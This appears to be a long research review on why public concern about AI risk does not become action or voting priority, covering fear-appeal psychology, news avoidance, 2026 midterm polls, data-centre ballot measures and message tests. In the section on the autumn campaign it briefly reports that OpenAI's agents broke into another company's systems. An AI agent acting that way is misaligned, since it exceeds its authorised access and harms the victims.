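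If she is certain that nothing she learns could change what she does, V is zero and she does not watch, even if she expects only a hundredth of the distress. Suppose instead she thinks she has a one-in-ten chance of learning something useful, such as which jobs are safer, and that this would be worth 50 points to her. V is 5, which is more than 4, so she watches. If she puts the chance at one in twenty, V is 2.5 and she switches to something else. To keep watching, she has to think the chance of learning something useful is at least 8% (4 ÷ 50).

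If a director makes the programme more frightening, D rises, and fewer viewers like her will watch unless V rises too. The rule also predicts that people will avoid some AI stories more than others. A family can learn from a story about voice-cloning fraud to agree on a password, but a story about extinction rarely gives one person anything so useful to do. A viewer who cares about strangers may still find the extinction story worth watching, because even a tiny chance of helping to prevent a catastrophe can have a large expected value if she counts everyone who would be saved.

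The rule leaves out curiosity, which leads people to watch horror films and read about murders that they can do nothing about. It is also easy to misuse, because nobody can observe D directly and a researcher could explain any choice afterwards by assuming the right amount of distress. The rule is useful only when it makes a prediction in advance, such as that people will look away less once they believe they can do something.

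### When a frightening message works

The rule concerns the choice to take in a message. The American communication researcher Kim Witte (1992), in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, set out what happens once the message has arrived. A fear appeal is a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat. In Witte's model, a person responds to one in four steps:

1. She judges the threat, which means how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to affect her. If it seems trivial or remote, she ignores the message.
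2. If the threat seems both serious and personal, she becomes afraid, and the fear makes her look for a way to respond.
3. She judges efficacy, which means whether an effective response exists and whether she could carry it out.
4. If she believes she can respond effectively, she acts to reduce the danger. If she doesn't, she acts to reduce the fear instead, by denying the danger, avoiding the subject or deciding that somebody is trying to manipulate her.

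Under this model, if listeners believe they can do nothing about extinction from AI, a more frightening warning will produce more denial and less action. A listener may conclude that the danger is hype, or that the people describing it want money or attention. A sceptic who had studied the arguments would say the same things, so it would be hard to tell the two apart in a poll.

Tests of fear appeals support only part of this. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is a meta-analysis that combines results from 127 articles, covering 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals had a modest but useful effect, moving attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average). If scores follow the usual bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the fear appeal would score higher than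 a randomly chosen person who did not about 58% of the time.

Fear appeals worked better when they also told people that they could respond effectively, as Witte's model predicts. Those without such a statement still worked on average, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which fear appeals backfired. This is the largest body of evidence on the question, and it gives little support to the popular belief that frightening people is counterproductive.

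The meta-analysis's findings may not apply to AI, because many of its studies are about health. A smoker who sees a frightening picture of a lung already knows she could quit, even if the message doesn't say so. A person who hears that AI could cause human extinction usually can't think of anything to do about it. The meta-analysis therefore contains few good tests of how people respond to a severe threat when they don't know what to do, which is the case that matters most here.

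In these experiments, a researcher shows participants the message, whereas elsewhere people can choose to avoid it. People who would have changed the channel at home stay in the experiment and may be persuaded like everyone else. A frightening film could therefore persuade most of the people who watch it and still reach few, because many others avoid it, expecting it to upset them.

### Gloom, sharing and effort

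A climate experiment shows that the same message can encourage one kind of response and discourage another. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science*, tested 11 ways of encouraging concern and action among 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a gloomy account of the effects of climate change. The researchers measured people's beliefs, their support for climate policies, their willingness to share information on social media and the effort they would put into a dull task, which was picking out certain numbers from a screen full of them. Each completed screen paid for planting a real tree.

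The gloomy message increased sharing by about 12%, more than any of the other ten approaches. It also reduced the effort people put into planting trees, as did several other approaches. None of the 11 increased that effort.

The difference in effort probably explains much of this. Sharing takes a tap on a screen, while the trees took several minutes of tedious work. A person who has just felt alarmed may also want to pass the feeling on. Witte's model could also explain the result if people who had just read about a global disaster felt that a few trees would make no difference. Or upset people may simply have had less patience for a boring task. We can't tell from the experiment which of these explanations is right.

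The result is consistent with the meta-analysis, which averages attitudes, intentions and behaviour together and so could hide differences between them. Together, the two findings suggest that a frightening video about AI could spread widely and change some opinions without leading viewers to do anything difficult. If so, a campaigner who counts shares would overestimate how many people were ready to act. This prediction comes from climate research, however, and people may respond differently to AI because they have had less time to grow tired of the subject.

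### Three proposed barriers to talk of extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) apply this kind of psychology to AI. They want the public to press for regulation, and they argue that three features of human psychology have kept three years of prominent warnings about extinction from producing a mass movement.

The first explanation is fear of death. Terror management theory holds that reminders of death make people anxious, and that they defend themselves by clinging to their existing view of the world and to their self-esteem. A warning that AI will kill everyone is such a reminder, so on this account it catches people's attention and they then dismiss it.

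They also argue that people have a poor intuition for exponential growth. Something that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years, but a person who sees the first year's increase and expects the same amount to be added every year will predict 11. If AI helps to build better AI and so improves at an accelerating rate, that person will think dangerous systems are much further away than they are, and a scenario in which they arrive soon will seem unrealistic.

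The last barrier is that some AI risks are hard to relate to personally. People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. Most people can picture losing a job or worrying about a child, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and the films that depict one make it look like fantasy.

These barriers would produce different reactions. A person who fears death understands the warning but avoids thinking about it. A person who misjudges exponential growth doesn't think the danger is near, so she feels no need to avoid the warning. A person who can't relate the warning to her own life may believe it but soon forget it. Only the first reaction is information avoidance, and a campaigner would need a different remedy for each.

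Trippenbach and colleagues took all three barriers from general psychology and did not test any of them on AI. They did test 18 messages about AI by having 1,063 Americans compare them with one another. Messages about extinction ranked last of six themes, behind themes such as jobs and children. The three barriers would predict this result, but there may be a simpler explanation. Respondents were asked which message would make them more likely to act, for example by signing a petition, and someone could pay close attention to a warning of extinction but still think a petition about jobs more likely to succeed.

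They also looked at online searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the open letter and the extinction statement of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. The timing fits the idea that people respond to harms they can imagine in their own families. The low number of searches for "AI extinction" is weak evidence about fear of death, since people who had never thought about extinction by AI, or had already read as much about it as they wanted, would not search for it either.

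Nuclear weapons are the obvious counterexample, because they threaten everyone with death and still produced a large protest movement. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people at the time remembered the Second World War and had seen pictures of Hiroshima, so nuclear war was not abstract to them. That answer is reasonable, but if people can face the prospect of mass death once it has some connection to their own experience, then the lack of that connection is the main barrier and fear of death is a minor one. Such warnings also did move the people who now campaign about AI, and Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that those people are unusual.

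The evidence on how people respond to reminders of death is uncertain. In *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2022), a group of laboratories repeated a classic experiment from terror management theory, in which thinking about death makes people defend their country more strongly against criticism. The effect did not appear. One failed repetition does not refute a theory supported by hundreds of studies, but it is a reason not to base a communication strategy on that theory. Polls on AI and human survival also do not show widespread denial.

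The psychology behind the argument about exponential growth is better supported, since many experiments confirm that people underestimate such growth, including educated people who know about the error. Those experiments don't show how much this error affects opinion about AI. A researcher could test that by asking people when they expect AI to gain various abilities, teaching a random half of them how doubling works, and seeing whether the lesson changes their predicted dates and their level of concern.

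### How many people avoid the news

Surveys show that many people avoid the news, though they ask about news in general rather than news about AI. The Reuters Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, asks people in 48 countries and territories whether they avoid the news. In 2026, 42% said they sometimes or often did, compared with 29% in 2017. In the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), Jim Egan, the survey report's lead author, describes the global figure as basically unchanged from 40% the year before. Interest in news has changed faster, falling by about 15 points in five years, from nearly two-thirds of people to less than half.

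The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025* asked people who avoid the news at least occasionally to choose their reasons from a list. The table's third column, which is not from the survey, matches each reason to one of the two mechanisms.

| Reason for avoiding news, 2025 | Share of avoiders | Mechanism it fits |
|---|---|---|
| It has a negative effect on my mood | 39% | Avoidance |
| I am worn out by the amount | 31% | Overload |
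| Too much coverage of war and conflict | 30% | Either |
| Too much coverage of politics | 29% | Either |
| There is nothing I can do with the information | 20% | Avoidance |
| It leads to arguments | 18% | Avoidance |
| It doesn't feel relevant to my life | 18% | Neither |
| It is too hard to understand | 9% | Overload |

Both mechanisms are common, and the same person often has both. The shares add up to 194%, so people chose about two of these reasons on average. A fifth of avoiders said there was nothing they could do with the information, which is the reason closest to the worked example. About seven in ten respondents avoid news at least occasionally, so this is roughly one in seven respondents overall. That is a sizeable group, but far too small for helplessness to be the main explanation for news avoidance.

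The Reuters Institute (2025) distinguishes consistent avoiders, who tend to have little interest in news and less education, from selective avoiders, who struggle with the amount of news and protect themselves by avoiding it at certain times or on certain topics. Nic Newman, the 2025 report's lead author, says in the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2025) that selective avoidance is "probably a perfectly reasonable reaction" to constant news from all sides. Someone who reads about AI on Saturday morning but never at bedtime counts as an avoider in this survey, and may be better informed than someone who never avoids the news.

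In *Too much news*, Moe and Ytre-Arne (2026) describe saturation, the point at which news stops seeming valuable and people need a break from it. They argue that people who reach this point have not stopped caring. In their example of a phone screen, the question "Will AI take my job?" appears between the war in Ukraine and a duchess's new outfit. Everything else in such a feed also draws on the reader's remaining patience, so she may skip a warning about AI for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

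News avoidance also varies widely between countries, from 11% in Japan to 63% in Bulgaria in 2025. On their own, limited attention and a universal dislike of bad news should produce much more similar figures, so the quality of the local media, the state of local politics and people's willingness to admit that they avoid news must matter too.

Young people are more likely than older people to say they feel powerless over large problems such as climate change and economic insecurity, and to find the news hard to follow (14% of news avoiders under 35). The Reuters Institute's *People are turning away from the news* finds that interest in news has fallen and avoidance has risen across 17 countries, especially among young people and people without degrees. Yet young Americans' opinion of AI has worsened more than any other group's. They evidently don't need to follow the news closely to become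 concerned, perhaps because they encounter AI at work, at college and on social media.

### Tired of hearing about AI

In a March 2026 online poll of 2,000 American adults by Talker Research, 54% said they were "getting tired of hearing" about AI, according to Scripps News' *More than half of Americans are 'getting tired of hearing' about AI*. 46% said AI was everywhere and nearly impossible to escape.

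Fear does not seem to be the main cause of this weariness. Only 30% of the people in the poll had a negative view of AI, so at least 24% were tired of hearing about it despite having a neutral or positive view. They may be tired of advertisements, colleagues recommending new tools, or buttons offering AI help in every program. The poll question did not distinguish between these and news about danger. It also measured a feeling, and people can keep reading about a subject they are tired of, as many voters say they do with elections.

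Another reason to be cautious about the size of the figure is that people rarely say they want to hear more about something already in the news every day. The poll's published results include no comparable figure for other subjects. If 54% were also tired of hearing about inflation, we would learn little about AI from the result.

### Evidence that people are paying attention

Other surveys suggest that Americans are following the subject more closely. Pew Research Center found that the share who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in June 2025. The Straits Times reported that in September 2026, 69% of Americans told Reuters and Ipsos they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. Because that news was about the dangers of AI, this finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public turns away from the subject as soon as it becomes frightening.

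Neither figure rules out avoidance. People can hear a lot about AI because there is more coverage, even if they skip a larger share of it than before. Someone who used to read 2 of 100 stories and now reads 10 of 1,000 sees more stories but skips a larger share. Pew's question also covers good news and advertising. People tend to overstate how closely they follow events, and some who said they followed the slowdown story may only have seen a headline.

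The Reuters/Ipsos poll suggests that following the news did not always lead to a judgement. Since 69% had followed the story and half gave no opinion on AI's impact on society, at least 19% had followed it but gave no opinion. Overload could explain this, but so could ambivalence or a sensible reluctance to sum up so large a subject in one word.

Some people also report acting on the warnings, such as the Britons who told Opinium they had cut back on AI. If these reports are accurate, Witte's model explains them well, because anyone can use a chatbot less right away. But they also show a weakness in the model as a guide for campaigners, because people may choose the easiest response, and using a chatbot less does little to reduce the risk of extinction.

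The case that information about AI drives people away rests mostly on research on other subjects. The overload curve comes from studies of business decisions, the best records of avoidance come from studies of investors, most of the evidence on fear comes from health research, and the finding about sharing and effort comes from research on climate change. The evidence on AI itself consists of one poll about weariness, some search data and a ranking of messages, none of which measured whether anyone looked away.

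Some of these findings from other subjects should apply to AI better than others. Memory and attention are limited whatever the subject, so overload is the safest to assume. How people respond to fear depends on what they think they can do about the threat, and AI differs most from smoking or pensions in this respect. A person can quit smoking or move her savings on her own, but she can reduce the risk of losing control of AI only by acting with many others.

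A fairly cheap experiment could test whether both mechanisms apply to AI. A news site could offer its readers an article about AI risk and randomly vary the line that introduces it. Some readers would learn that the article takes two minutes to read, some that it explains what they can do, some both and some neither. If overload keeps people away, mentioning the short reading time should lead more of them to open the article. If people avoid the subject because they feel helpless, mentioning what they can do should matter more.

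## Why widespread concern does not always become a priority

Voters can find the news about AI alarming and still base their vote on other issues. Jain reported that in The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, while 6% put AI among their top two issues. Of all respondents, 25% thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

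| | AI among top two issues | AI not among top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called extinction likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Did not call it likely | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of the voters who called extinction likely made AI a top issue (2 ÷ 27), compared with about 5% of the others (4 ÷ 73). Because the published figures are rounded, the 7% could be anything from 4% to 11%, so the two groups may not differ. Most of the voters who made AI a top issue did not call extinction likely, and presumably had other concerns, such as jobs.

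Respondents could choose only two issues, which explains some of the gap between concern and priority. AI would score zero on this question even if every voter ranked it third.

### The same gap in five countries

The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants the public to press for safer AI, surveyed more than 10,000 people for *On the Razor's Edge* (Trippenbach et al., 2025), with about 2,000 each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Of the respondents, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Yet respondents rated the use of AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

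People expect AI to worsen some of the problems they rank above it. When Seismic ran its survey in Sweden with a local think tank, Futurion (2026), Swedes named war and terrorism, and crime and violence, as the biggest problems in society and expected AI to aggravate both. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) argues that American voters likewise see AI and the cost of living as one threat. This is the firm's interpretation, but it illustrates how issue rankings can understate concern about AI. A man who fears that AI will take his job may answer "unemployment", and the pollster will not count him as concerned about AI.

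Search data show what people look up without a pollster's prompting. Searches for "AI regulation" rose after news of suicides linked to chatbots, such as that of the teenager Adam Raine, while searches for "AI extinction" stayed rare. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. On this account, one vivid death can draw more attention than many warnings. But searches measure attention, which may last only days, and there was no ranking of issues before and after the news, so we can't tell whether anyone's priorities changed.

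### Why someone who expects disaster might rank it low

In 2006 the psychologist Elke Weber argued that people have a "finite pool of worry", so worrying more about one danger makes them worry less about others. If she is right, concern about high prices and the war with Iran, which began in February 2026, may have left Americans less worried about AI.

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test whether a new worry displaces an older one. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and found little sign that the pandemic had reduced their concern about climate change. Matthew Sisco, Weber and others later found that attention to climate change fell as attention to the pandemic rose, but that people who worried more about one tended to worry more about the other. A new threat seems to draw attention away from an older one without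 making people worry less about it.

American opinion in 2026 fits that distinction. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, that the share of adults highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment rose from 41% to 53% in a year of war and rising prices. National totals don't show how each person's concerns changed, so a better test would follow the same people for a year and see whether those who became more worried about the war became less worried about AI.

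Timing may matter too, since voters can think extinction is likely but expect it long after the next election. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found that more than twice as many Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years as within ten. People also rank AI higher when asked about the years ahead. Zhang and Johnson, in *AI becomes a top global concern*, describe a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, placing it ahead of immigration and energy security. The survey differs from the American ones in too many ways to prove that the time horizon was the reason. If it was, people who expect a disaster within five years should rank AI much higher than those who expect one in fifty, and pollsters could check this by asking people when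 they expect it.

Another explanation is that voters don't see any candidate offering a solution. In July 2026, 51% of American adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. Voters who see no difference between the candidates on AI have no reason to base their vote on it, however frightened they are. The same sense of helplessness may also lead people to avoid the subject. If the lack of a choice explains why AI is a low priority, it should matter more to voters in districts where the candidates openly disagree about it. Researchers could test this by comparing those districts with others.

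Under the remaining explanations, people who answer "likely" do not firmly believe it. A voter may be guessing, in which case it is reasonable for her to give more weight to a grocery bill she is sure about. Or she may say "likely" to express dislike of AI companies, because her answer has no consequences for her. A pollster could detect guessing by asking for a percentage and repeating the question a month later, since guesses should change more than firm beliefs. A researcher could detect insincere answers by giving each participant ten dollars to keep or divide among several causes, including one that reduces the danger from AI. A sincere person who thinks nothing can help would also keep the money, so the researcher would need to ask about that separately.

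In The Argument's figures, voters who expect extinction ranked AI barely higher than other voters did. Limited attention alone would not explain this, because it would lower AI's rank overall but should still leave these voters ranking it well above where others do. For most of them, calling extinction likely seems to have had little connection with how they thought about voting, perhaps because they were unsure, saw no remedy, thought it far off or did not quite mean it.

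### AI in the autumn campaign

The Argument conducted its poll before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems and before the public warnings of September. Those events could have changed voters' priorities before the congressional elections on 3 November. *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a Punchbowl News survey published in the spring, found that only 6% of senior congressional staff thought AI or data centres would be among voters' three most important issues, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living.

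Four polls show how much of a priority AI was for the public. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports on a survey that ran from 28 September to 4 October, according to The Straits Times' *From affordability to AI, the Issues driving the US Midterms* (2026). In an earlier poll, in July, Pew Research Center (2026) let voters answer in their own words. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) gives the results of an AP-NORC poll and Gallup's figure for data centres, and UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections* gives Gallup's other figures.

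| Poll in 2026 | Question | Top answer | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, July, registered voters | The one issue they would most like candidates to discuss | Cost of living, 15% | Under 4% |
| Pew, September–October, registered voters | Very important to their vote (16 issues rated) | Economy, 84% | 44% |
| AP-NORC, October, 1,119 adults | Among the most important issues in their vote | Economy, 85% | 35% |
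| Gallup, October, 1,057 registered voters | Extremely important to their vote (11 issues rated) | Economy and healthcare, 50% each | Data centre construction, 30% |

Pew's 44% and The Argument's 6% are not directly comparable, because a voter could call every issue on Pew's list very important. The shares for its 16 issues add up to 823%, so the average voter called about eight of them very important. AI came 11th, just behind abortion and gun policy and slightly ahead of the environment and climate. In Gallup's poll, data centre construction was one point above climate change, which came last.

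Other evidence suggests that AI is a higher priority for voters. Vanguard's *US midterms* (2026) reports that a September poll by Emerson College found AI regulation among the most important factors in people's votes, along with the Iran war, jobs, tariffs, petrol prices and immigration. Still, the gap that The Argument found in June had not closed by October, when most Americans were concerned about AI but most also ranked several other issues above it.

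Democrats gave AI more weight than Republicans did in Pew's autumn poll, by 54% to 34%, but they also tended to rate other issues as more important. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that Democrats placed greater importance than Republicans on most issues in Gallup's poll. In Pew's poll, Democrats scored about 13 points higher on the average issue, so roughly seven points of the 20-point gap are specific to AI.

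### Data centres, bills, jobs and control

Data centres had more influence on the election than AI's place in these rankings would suggest. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that in its exit poll, over half of voters called data centres a major factor, and big majorities opposed having one in their community. About nine in ten voters called the cost of living a major factor, and about as many said the same of government corruption. When voters picked a single issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second (CBS News, 2026).

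The clearest results came from ballot measures, on which people vote directly. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers in Talking Points Memo, reports that 40 of 41 measures against data centres passed, including a ban on building them in Ohio and a 180-day halt in Maine. The count is a little generous, since one of the 41 dealt with battery storage in Kansas. A ballot measure also lets a Republican vote against a data centre without voting for a Democrat. CBS found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

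The same researchers argue that the issue helped Democrats. In their August survey of 1,000 adults, opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. This does not show that the issue won Democrats any votes. Some voters may have turned against data centres because they were already angry with President Trump, who strongly supported building them.

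Few opponents of data centres gave fear of AI as their reason. When the researchers asked them to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% distrust of AI or its industry, and 10% the cost of utilities. The 13% includes people who distrust the companies rather than the technology. Everyone asked was free to mention AI, whereas Quinnipiac had not offered its respondents an answer about AI itself.

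Electricity prices had become an election issue of their own a year earlier. The Associated Press's *Voters' Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) describes how Georgia's voters removed two Republicans from the state's utility commission after Georgia Power raised bills six times in two years. Analysts attributed rising bills across the country partly to data centres, but also to work on the grid and protection against extreme weather, so people could vote on their electricity bills without having any opinion about AI.

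These concerns do overlap. In the CBS exit poll, voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. A person who distrusts AI may also prefer to talk about water or noise, because a local council can act on those.

Concern about jobs is harder to separate out. Vanguard reported that half of Americans told Pew they were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, but many of them probably chose "the economy" in an issue ranking. None of these polls asked how much loss of control over AI mattered to people's votes. The 44% in Pew's poll could include voters who fear a rogue AI system, voters who fear losing their jobs and voters who object to a data center near their homes.

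Campaigners had not necessarily seen this coming. None of the six themes in Trippenbach and colleagues' message test of October 2025 was data centres.

### Whether it takes a crisis

Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed The Argument's poll with Jain, worries that only a crisis will make AI a priority. Jain compares the issue to abortion. Polls showed that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, which had guaranteed a right to abortion, was unpopular, but they did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. Jain also found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering or manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI so far. People seem to want strong measures where AI's effects are already visible.

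The abortion example also suggests that the effect of a shock may not last. Pew found in 2026 that abortion was considerably less central to Democratic voters than it had been four years earlier. The crisis view is also hard to test unless its supporters say in advance what would count as a crisis. AI stayed in the lower half of Pew's list even after the summer's break-in and September's warnings, but a supporter could reply that these events were not serious enough because nobody had died.

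Others think AI has already become a higher priority. They can point to the 15-country survey, the ballot measures, and politicians such as Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas, who made data centres central to winning campaigns. This is good evidence that an issue connected with AI can become a priority without a catastrophe. Higher bills and large, visible buildings were enough, at least where voters had a way to reject data centres.

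It is much weaker evidence about the fear of losing control of AI, which does not affect anyone's monthly bills. The size of any rise is also unknown, because these pollsters have not published answers to the same ranking question from both before and after the autumn. The Argument could fill much of that gap by asking voters again for their top two issues, with data centres, jobs and loss of control as separate choices.

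## What tests of messages and talks have found

Some campaigners don't want to wait for a crisis to make AI a priority, so they test which messages influence people now. Many of these tests study framing, which means presenting the same subject through one aspect, such as jobs or extinction. The results are easy to misread because the tests measure different things. A person can find a warning more compelling than other messages without believing it, or believe it without acting on it.

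### Ranking messages against one another

The October 2025 test in which extinction came last covered six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote three messages on each theme, all of similar length, and showed them online to 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the 18 messages, picked at random, and chose the most and least compelling.

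Pollsters call this method maximum difference scaling. It forces people to choose between messages, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can give every message top marks. The simplest way to score a message is to take the number of times people chose it as most compelling, subtract the number of times they chose it as least compelling, and divide the result by the number of times they saw it. If people see a message about jobs 1,000 times, and choose it as most compelling 400 times and as least compelling 150 times, its score is (400 − 150) ÷ 1,000, or +0.25. If they also see a message about extinction 1,000 times, and choose it as most compelling 200 times and as least compelling 350 times, its score is −0.15.

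Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least from one message to another. Existential risk ranked last or second to last of the six themes in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18), so chance is unlikely to explain a large gap between themes.

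A message with a low score may still persuade people. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so if all the messages appear equally often, their scores must average zero however good or bad they are. Someone alarmed by all 18 messages could make exactly the same choices as someone alarmed by none. A message could also score near zero either because half the country loves it and the other half hates it, or because nobody feels strongly about it.

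Each theme had only three messages, so one badly chosen sentence could also lower a whole theme's score. This happened with mental health, where a line about a chatbot that was a good therapist until it made the user doubt reality did very poorly. Without that line, the theme would have scored about zero. Better sentences about extinction might also have raised that theme's score, though Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme mattered more than its style.

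The test asked people which message would make them more likely to act, but it did not measure whether the messages changed their beliefs or led them to do anything, such as sign a petition. Focus groups suggest that the winning theme, jobs, may not produce much political action. Participants cared a great deal about jobs, but they often saw retraining or protecting their position as their own responsibility and rarely connected the risk to politics.

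Trippenbach and colleagues work on public campaigns and policy. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, one at the campaign agency Blue State and one at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They have good reason to want an accurate ranking, since a campaign built on a bad message would waste their money. But they also use the ranking to support their preferred strategy of building demand for regulation through everyday concerns.

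### An hour at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He presented the book's argument for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that AI trained on human writing might understand human values better. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

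In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the same audience members the same questions before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. Kestin and Soares treated each answer as the midpoint of its range, so "40–60%" counted as 50%.

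Of about 180 people who attended, 89 completed both surveys. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but their mean estimate rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

The median overstates the change because it can only jump from the midpoint of one answer range to another. If 44 of the 89 people had chosen 60% or more before the talk, the median would have been 50%. One more person choosing 60% or more afterwards would have raised it to 70%, even if nobody else had changed their answer. In fact, 54 people gave the same answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The rise in the mean equals about 16 points for each of the 35 people who changed (6.4 × 89 ÷ 35), or roughly one answer range.

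The table groups the results by how much people said they had already heard about the subject. It leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
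| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers were the most likely to move up, which makes sense if the others had already heard the arguments. But that was only nine of 15 people (60%), and the two experts who moved down are too few to show anything about experts. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event. People who have just spent an hour hearing new arguments may decide that they knew less than they thought, which could create some of the pattern.

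Answers rose for 29 people and fell for 6, a difference that chance does not explain. The harder problem is the lack of a comparison group, such as people who spent the same hour at a talk on something else. Some people may have given a higher answer because they felt the speaker expected it, although the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered the first survey but could not be matched to the second. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise across all 129 people would be 4.4 points.

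The audience had also chosen to come and was already worried. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 YouGov poll with the same wording. That left little room for an increase, and the figure rose to 96% after the talk, though the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, so he had an interest in showing that the talk persuaded people. He and Kestin published the counts for each group and acknowledged the self-selection and the possible pressure to agree.

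### Hearing the other side

Written arguments have moved people less. Katja Grace's *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) describes what she calls a casual survey of how Americans react to arguments that AI is risky. The survey had about 570 participants, according to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary. When people also read counterarguments, more of them lowered their estimate of existential risk than raised it. When they read only the arguments for risk, they were slightly more likely to raise it, and the average increase was 1.3%.

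The Harvard audience also heard counterarguments, but mostly raised their estimates. The difference could be because Soares was there to answer each counterargument, because he had an hour, or because his listeners had chosen to attend. Grace's survey also found that people gave different estimates, and changed them by different amounts, depending on whether they typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button. The use of seven ranges at Harvard may therefore have affected the size of the shift.

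### More detail about the same dangers

*What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes a Clearer Thinking study of 403 Americans that tested whether a longer description of a danger worries people more than a short one, as it should if facts alone raise concern. The study randomly assigned 200 people to read a one-sentence definition of each of 16 concerns. The other 203 read the same definitions, each followed by a fuller description with examples, such as scammers who clone a child's voice and phone the parents for money.

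People who read the full descriptions were 0.14 points more concerned on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that could be due to chance. Travis M. concludes that the extra information made no difference, but the study is too small to support that. Since the result was not significant, its margin of error must be at least 0.14 points, so the true effect could be zero or as large as 0.28.

Everyone in the study read about 16 dangers, so the comparison tested the effect of adding detail, not the effect of hearing about the dangers at all. Clearer Thinking asked about general concern at the start and again at the end, which could have shown whether the whole exercise worried people, but Travis M. gives no figure for the change. At the start, 55% of participants were already highly concerned about AI's effect on society.

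### Wording and substance

Critics of writing about AI often object to anthropomorphic language, which describes a machine as if it were human. They fear that people who read that a program "thinks" or "decides" will overrate what it can do. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this on Americans recruited through Prolific between January and May 2026, keeping the 815 who passed a reading test.

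Each person answered questions about AI, read three articles and answered the questions again. There were five sets of articles. Two were about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and two were about recommendation systems, which choose what people see on sites such as YouTube. The two sets on each topic had the same content, but only one used human terms. For example, one said that nobody fully understands how the models "think", and the other said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. The fifth set, which Hou and colleagues called "Doomsday", was about catastrophic risks and severe harm to society.

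The human terms made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues compared the two styles on 13 measures, including who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, and whether it will replace doctors and teachers. When data for both technologies were combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 measures and was inconclusive on the 13th.

Hou and colleagues found that the 97 people who read the articles about severe risks came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make AI safe. The Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data are if views changed than if they did not, was about 147,000 for society and 37 for safety testing. The study also found moderate evidence that the articles did not change how responsible people held users or developers for harm, or how much they expected AI to replace human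 workers.

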